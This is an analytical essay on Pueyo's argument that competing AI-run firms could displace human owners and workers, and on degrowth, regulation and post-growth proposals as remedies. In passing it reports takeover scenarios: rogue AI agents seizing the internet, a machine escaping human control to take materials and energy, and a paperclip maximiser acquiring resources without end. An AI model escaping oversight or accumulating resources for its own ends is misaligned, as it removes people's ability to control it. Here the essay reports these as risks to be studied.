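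The point about trading is weak, because a trading program's gains go to whoever owns the shares. The point about competition depends on how much paying its owners slows a firm's growth, and the effect can be very small. If the slower firm in the earlier fifty-year example paid its owners 0.1% of its capital each year instead of 6%, it would grow at 9.9% against its rival's 10%. After 50 years it would still have about 49% of the two firms' combined capital, and its owners would receive about 11 a year, more than the whole firm earned in its first year. The firm would take over 750 years to fall to half its rival's size, or about 140 years if superintelligence raised both growth rates tenfold.

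Selection would thus reduce payments quickly at first but take a very long time to eliminate them. Owners could live well on what remained, unless the price of essentials rose as fast as their income. In that case they would face the same problem as the workers whom Bostrom hoped to make rich.

Someone would also have to create the ownerless firms. Shareholders are unlikely to vote to give their companies away, and a neoliberal state would be among the last to cancel shareholders' rights. Foundations have controlled the Danish companies Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk for decades, but foundation-controlled firms have not driven other firms out of business.

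A more likely route is that owners would sell their shares. If firms stopped paying dividends, shareholders who needed money would sell some of their holdings, and automated firms might be the highest bidders. Each sale would bring the economy closer to the one Pueyo describes without infringing anyone's rights. Korinek and Stiglitz see the same danger with land and energy, which impatient people might sell to machines that could pay more, and they suggest that restricting such sales may be necessary.

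Whether anyone imposed restrictions like these would depend on the state. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that governments might require AIs to obey the state rather than the companies that made them, which would let governments decide owners' incomes. Carvalho expects the leading AI companies to become part of the security state, and a group with that much power could ban the rivals that Pueyo thinks would outcompete it. Owners would be in real danger if machines also ran the government, so that no human could enforce a claim to property. Pueyo expects government to become increasingly automated, but competition between firms would not be enough to bring that about.

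Pueyo compares the rise of AI to the way the bourgeoisie, the class of merchants and industrialists, displaced the aristocracy. Marxists expected workers to displace the bourgeoisie. Pueyo thinks AIs are better placed to do so because, like the bourgeoisie and unlike workers, they bring an advance in processing information and controlling production. But the bourgeoisie pursued its own interests, while the AIs in his scenario serve firms. Many aristocrats also stayed rich after losing power. For example, the Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in central London.

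The samurai, whom Carvalho mentions, are a better example for Pueyo than the English dukes. They were expert swordsmen who lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. The dukes owned land, but the samurai lived largely on stipends, which the government abolished in the 1870s.

Pueyo also compares the change he has in mind to one early in the history of life, when DNA replaced RNA as the main store of genetic information. The comparison conveys the scale of the change, but cells still use RNA to carry instructions and build proteins, so it fits a future in which people keep a subordinate role at least as well as one without people. Owners and governments, unlike RNA, can also foresee such a change and make rules to prevent it.

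## Degrowth as the remedy: reasons, objections and later uptake

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo sees "formidable obstacles" to preventing such an outcome by regulating competitive markets. Under this option, markets would keep producing technology and wealth while the law guaranteed people a share.

### Why Pueyo doubts that regulation is enough

One obstacle to degrowth is that governments can't easily take back power they have given to markets. A state that taxes or regulates more than its neighbours may lose investment to them. Pueyo expects this to get harder as every part of life comes to depend on computers and firms get better at shaping what people want. Voters who rely on automated firms for their food, news and friendships may not want anyone to restrain those firms.

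Governments have sometimes reclaimed such power, as when they nationalised failing banks in 2008. The bigger difficulty is that this obstacle also counts against Pueyo's remedy. If states are too weak to tax automated firms, they are presumably too weak to put whole markets under democratic control. His best answer is that the obstacle grows with time, so a change still possible now may not be possible later.

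Harmful software is also hard to define in law. Pueyo quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who said in 2015 that rules on nuclear weapons deal with objects and materials, whereas rules on AI would have to cover "a bewildering variety of software that we cannot yet describe". This difficulty matters because Pueyo thinks a ban on particular features of AI is one of the few regulations neoliberals might accept.

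Lawmakers could avoid the problem by regulating hardware. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, suggest limiting data centres' energy use or capping computing through "compute budgets". Inspectors can count chips and power stations much as they count nuclear materials.

But such limits would need constant revision. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that between 2022 and 2024, the size of the smallest model that could score above 60% on a standard test of knowledge halved every 3.3 months. The estimate rests on only five models, but if the trend continued, a legal limit on size would have to fall to about a twelfth of its value each year to keep excluding models with the same abilities.

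One of Pueyo's arguments against regulated markets compares people who live off automated firms to parasites. A parasite's host surpasses it in information and control, and the parasite survives only by breeding fast. A tapeworm, for example, can shed hundreds of thousands of eggs a day. People have no equivalent strategy, so Pueyo thinks their income would be unstable as long as firms compete.

However, competition penalises a firm for supporting people only if its rivals don't have to support them too. Suppose two firms start out the same size and grow at 10% and 8% a year, or at 7% and 5% if both are taxed. Either way, the faster firm will be about two and a half times as large as the slower one after 50 years. Pensioners already live off firms they don't work for, and they rely on the law to protect them.

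The tax would have to apply nearly everywhere, or untaxed firms abroad would outgrow the rest. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, so such agreements are possible. They are also fragile, since the United States later secured exemptions for its own companies.

### Changing what competition rewards

Pueyo wants markets under democratic control, beginning with the rules of international integration, but he doesn't conclude that governments must plan the whole economy. He thinks a lot of research is needed on how democracies could use self-organising processes. He rejects the "old recipe" of setting minimum standards and trusting competition to do the rest. He argues that if governments can't control a mass of firms evolving in harmful directions, they should change the forces that drive the evolution.

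In terms of his equation, a firm that contributed more to wages (w) would attract more demand, and one that used more natural resources (R) would attract less. Firms would still grow at different rates, but those that treated people and nature well would grow fastest.

Pueyo suggests using the common good balance sheet, a table of indicators of a firm's social and environmental performance that comes from the Austrian writer Christian Felber. The public helps to design it, the firm fills it in and, ideally, independent auditors check the result. Buyers, lenders and governments can consult it when deciding which firms to deal with. Pueyo proposes adding an indicator of the danger posed by the software a firm develops or uses.

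Suppose a city is buying school meals. One caterer charges €100, and another, which pays better wages and has a better score, charges €105. If the city treats the better score as worth a 10% discount, it compares €100 with €94.50 and chooses the second caterer. If enough buyers do the same, economic selection starts to favour employees.

The discount has to outweigh what a firm saves by behaving badly. If a fully automated caterer could supply the meals for €20, a 10% discount wouldn't help its rival, and the city would have to pay five times as much to keep the cooks employed. Pueyo sees the balance sheet as an addition to regulation, so he could call for taxes or bans here. But those measures require a strong government, which he doubts will be available.

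Scores also tempt firms to improve their results on paper instead of their behaviour, and superintelligent firms would be very good at that. Russell's difficulty also applies here, because auditors can't easily score software that nobody can describe. But unlike legislators, auditors can judge each firm's software separately and revise a score without waiting for a new law.

Pueyo expects a change in personal values to help reduce the danger from AI. Fewer people would want to build dangerous AI, and those who did would be more likely to have friends or colleagues who noticed and interfered. Firms would also be under less pressure to innovate, so technology might advance more slowly. He admits that even then it would be hard to decide democratically how far to develop AI.

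### Whether elites would help

Rich people can usually protect themselves from pollution, scarcity and injustice, so movements that oppose these things often have to fight the rich. Pueyo thinks superintelligence is different because it threatens managers and owners too. He gives social movements the new task of helping elites understand which policies are in the elites' own interest. Elites would gradually lose their privileges under degrowth, but they would live much better than in his neoliberal scenario. He expects few of them to accept this at first, but hopes those few could start a "snowball effect".

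Pueyo's appeal to owners is weaker if they could keep their incomes for a long time, which seems likely. Even an owner who believed him would have to weigh a sure loss of privilege under degrowth against an uncertain and perhaps distant loss without it.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes something like a snowball effect on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. He warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay or its general direction.

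These executives asked for much less than degrowth. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, shared safety standards and limits on the pace of progress in democracies, and whatever agreement was possible with authoritarian governments. He added that progress "will still seem fast". The executives thought their own products might be catastrophic, but this had not turned them against growth, and they intended to keep building those products more slowly.

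Competition helps explain why. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them. Suppose ten companies each contribute two percentage points to a total 20% risk of catastrophe. A company that stops on its own gives up its business and reduces the risk only to 18%, so its owners might carry on even if they sincerely want all ten to stop.

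Pueyo can reply that he needs elites to stop opposing laws that bind all companies, rather than any one company to stop alone. The employees did ask the US government to support an international effort to control the pace. But companies can also use such laws for their own benefit. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspected that the September announcements were a bid for "regulatory capture", in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves.

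In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that the public should demand more from AI companies than promises of economic growth. Such public pressure seems a more reliable basis for Pueyo's programme than the self-interest of elites, who can protect themselves from AI without accepting degrowth.

### Deadlines and rival states

Pueyo warns that degrowth will work only if it comes before a possible point of no return, which might arrive well before superintelligence. While still more intelligent than the machines, people could become so dependent on automated firms, and so influenced by them, that they could no longer change course, and they might not notice when this happened.

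Forecasters now expect general AI sooner than they did when Pueyo wrote. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. Six years is very little time to reform world trade, the aims of firms and the values of the people in them. A pause in AI development would be quicker to arrange and could allow more time for these reforms. But if a pause removed the danger, elites would lose their reason to accept the reforms.

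A country that slowed down alone might also fall behind. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, allows before Chinese projects "pull ahead". Degrowth could make that lead harder to keep, because a shrinking economy would have less to spend on research and defence. Pueyo's answer is international reform, but he doesn't explain how to win over a powerful state that refuses.

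China also poses a problem for Pueyo's diagnosis, because its government directs industry far more than neoliberal theory allows. The United States built the atomic bomb through a government project. Abolishing neoliberalism might therefore not end a race between states. Pueyo's broader criticism of the "logic of growth" could cover states that pursue output or power, but his equation describes firms' earnings, so he would need a separate argument to show that competition between states selects for the same thing.

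### Whether growth makes people safer

Some economists think growth can reduce the risk of human extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stagnation isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. If existing weapons created a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, a world that never changed would have a 63% chance of extinction over 1,000 years. If new technology doubled the yearly risk for a century and then eliminated it, the total risk would be 18%.

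Growth can also make safety more affordable. A poor society that spends 5% of its income on safety may have to give up food, while a rich one gives up luxuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high.

Their second argument depends on a planner who becomes more willing to pay for safety as society gets richer. Pueyo's scenario has no such planner, and the wealth belongs to firms that have no reason to protect people. Even today's governments may spend too little on preventing extinction. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister whose lecture the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, attributes this partly to the fact that the benefits go to the whole world and to future generations, while the cost falls only on those who pay for prevention.

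The case for growth is a stronger objection to degrowth in general than to limits on AI. A country could slow the development of advanced AI and still invest in vaccines and secure software. Under degrowth it could still make these investments, but it would have to fund them from a smaller economy.

Naudé (2023), in *We Already Live in a Degrowth World*, objects that degrowth would make societies less inventive and more divided. Growth in Western countries has slowed since the 1970s, and he connects this with a decline in new businesses, original research and trust. In the United States, entrepreneurs fell from 7.8% of the working population in 1985 to 3.9% in 2014, and public trust in government fell from 77% in 1964 to 17% in 2019. Naudé argues that without growth, one group can gain only at another's expense. The resulting conflict would make it harder to reach the international agreements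 that Pueyo's remedy requires.

But the United States has had slow growth, not degrowth, and its output per person has more than doubled since the early 1970s. Americans' trust in government also fell steeply in the late 1960s, when the economy was booming and the Vietnam War was dividing the country. Naudé's worry about conflict is still reasonable, because people resist redistribution more when growth can't make up for what they lose. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can, as one way out of stagnation, but for Pueyo AGI would bring the danger closer.

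### How others have taken up the argument

At the 2018 summer school in Cerbère, in the south of France, Pueyo urged the degrowth movement to prepare for much more advanced AI, because the technology would probably be radically different by the time the movement's proposals became mainstream. He particularly wanted participants' ideas about how social movements could best use the threat to elites.

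Eight years later, O'Neill and colleagues named only two exceptions to the neglect of AI in post-growth research: Pueyo's article and a 2024 study that assessed a type of machine learning by Ivan Illich's standard of "conviviality", which requires tools to increase people's independence and stay under their control. O'Neill and colleagues cite Pueyo when they warn that developing AGI in a neoliberal economy could be disastrous. Their "economic alignment problem" is that AI is unlikely to serve human wellbeing if the economy that produces it does not.

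Their first proposal is to replace optimising with satisficing, which means meeting several needs well enough without pursuing any one aim to the extreme. An AI might have to help provide everyone with enough food and housing while keeping pollution and water use below fixed limits. They take such limits from economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram with people's basic needs on the inner ring and environmental ceilings on the outer one.

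Modest targets don't guarantee modest behaviour, however. Bostrom has pointed out that a machine told to make a fixed number of paperclips might keep acquiring resources forever to be more certain that it had made enough. Pueyo's argument also suggests that firms that optimised would outgrow firms that satisficed unless the same rules applied to both.

Resource caps are rules of that kind, and they also prevent the rebound effect, because firms could not use more energy in total than the cap allowed, however efficient machines became. But automated firms could still outbid households for the available energy, so people would need guaranteed shares or free public services, which O'Neill and colleagues also support.

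They would govern AI as a commons, a resource that people manage together under shared rules. AI companies could become non-profit organisations under collective ownership, or governments could take over development, either nationally or through an international laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. They quote Aschenbrenner in support, who also argues that growth can reduce risk. An international laboratory would do the most to end the race, because a national one would still have foreign rivals.

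O'Neill and colleagues also prefer "tool AI", specialised systems that help people solve particular problems, to agents that make decisions for them. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Competition favours agents, however, because firms whose machines can act without waiting for people have an advantage. The preference for tools is also somewhat at odds with their suggestion that AGI might one day help societies distribute goods according to need instead of price.

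They differ from Pueyo on how machines would come to pursue growth. They fear that developing AGI in a growth economy would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", whereas Pueyo expects the goal to emerge from competition without anyone programming it. If training were the cause, developers could solve the problem by choosing a different goal, but under the competition Pueyo describes, a developer who did so might lose business to others.

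Pueyo's explanation is more plausible, because AI companies compete for customers and investment but don't train their models to raise GDP. O'Neill and colleagues also recognise this competition, and several of their reforms would reduce it.

More writers on growth have since turned to AI. Matthias Schmelzer and Steffen Lange's "The case for AI degrowth" appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and DegrowthUK (2026) shared it in October. In November, Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) introduced a proposed "Limits to AI Act" to protect humanity and the natural world.

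In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, published in the summer of 2026, Rollo calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania". He works for an organisation that campaigns for a steady-state economy and sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which had adopted a resolution for a moratorium on AGI in June. Rollo doesn't mention Pueyo, and the danger he describes is closer to the one Yudkowsky describes. He fears a machine that escapes human control and takes materials and energy for its own purposes, and he blames the pursuit of growth for companies' willingness to risk building it. Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove much of that danger, but not the one Pueyo describes.
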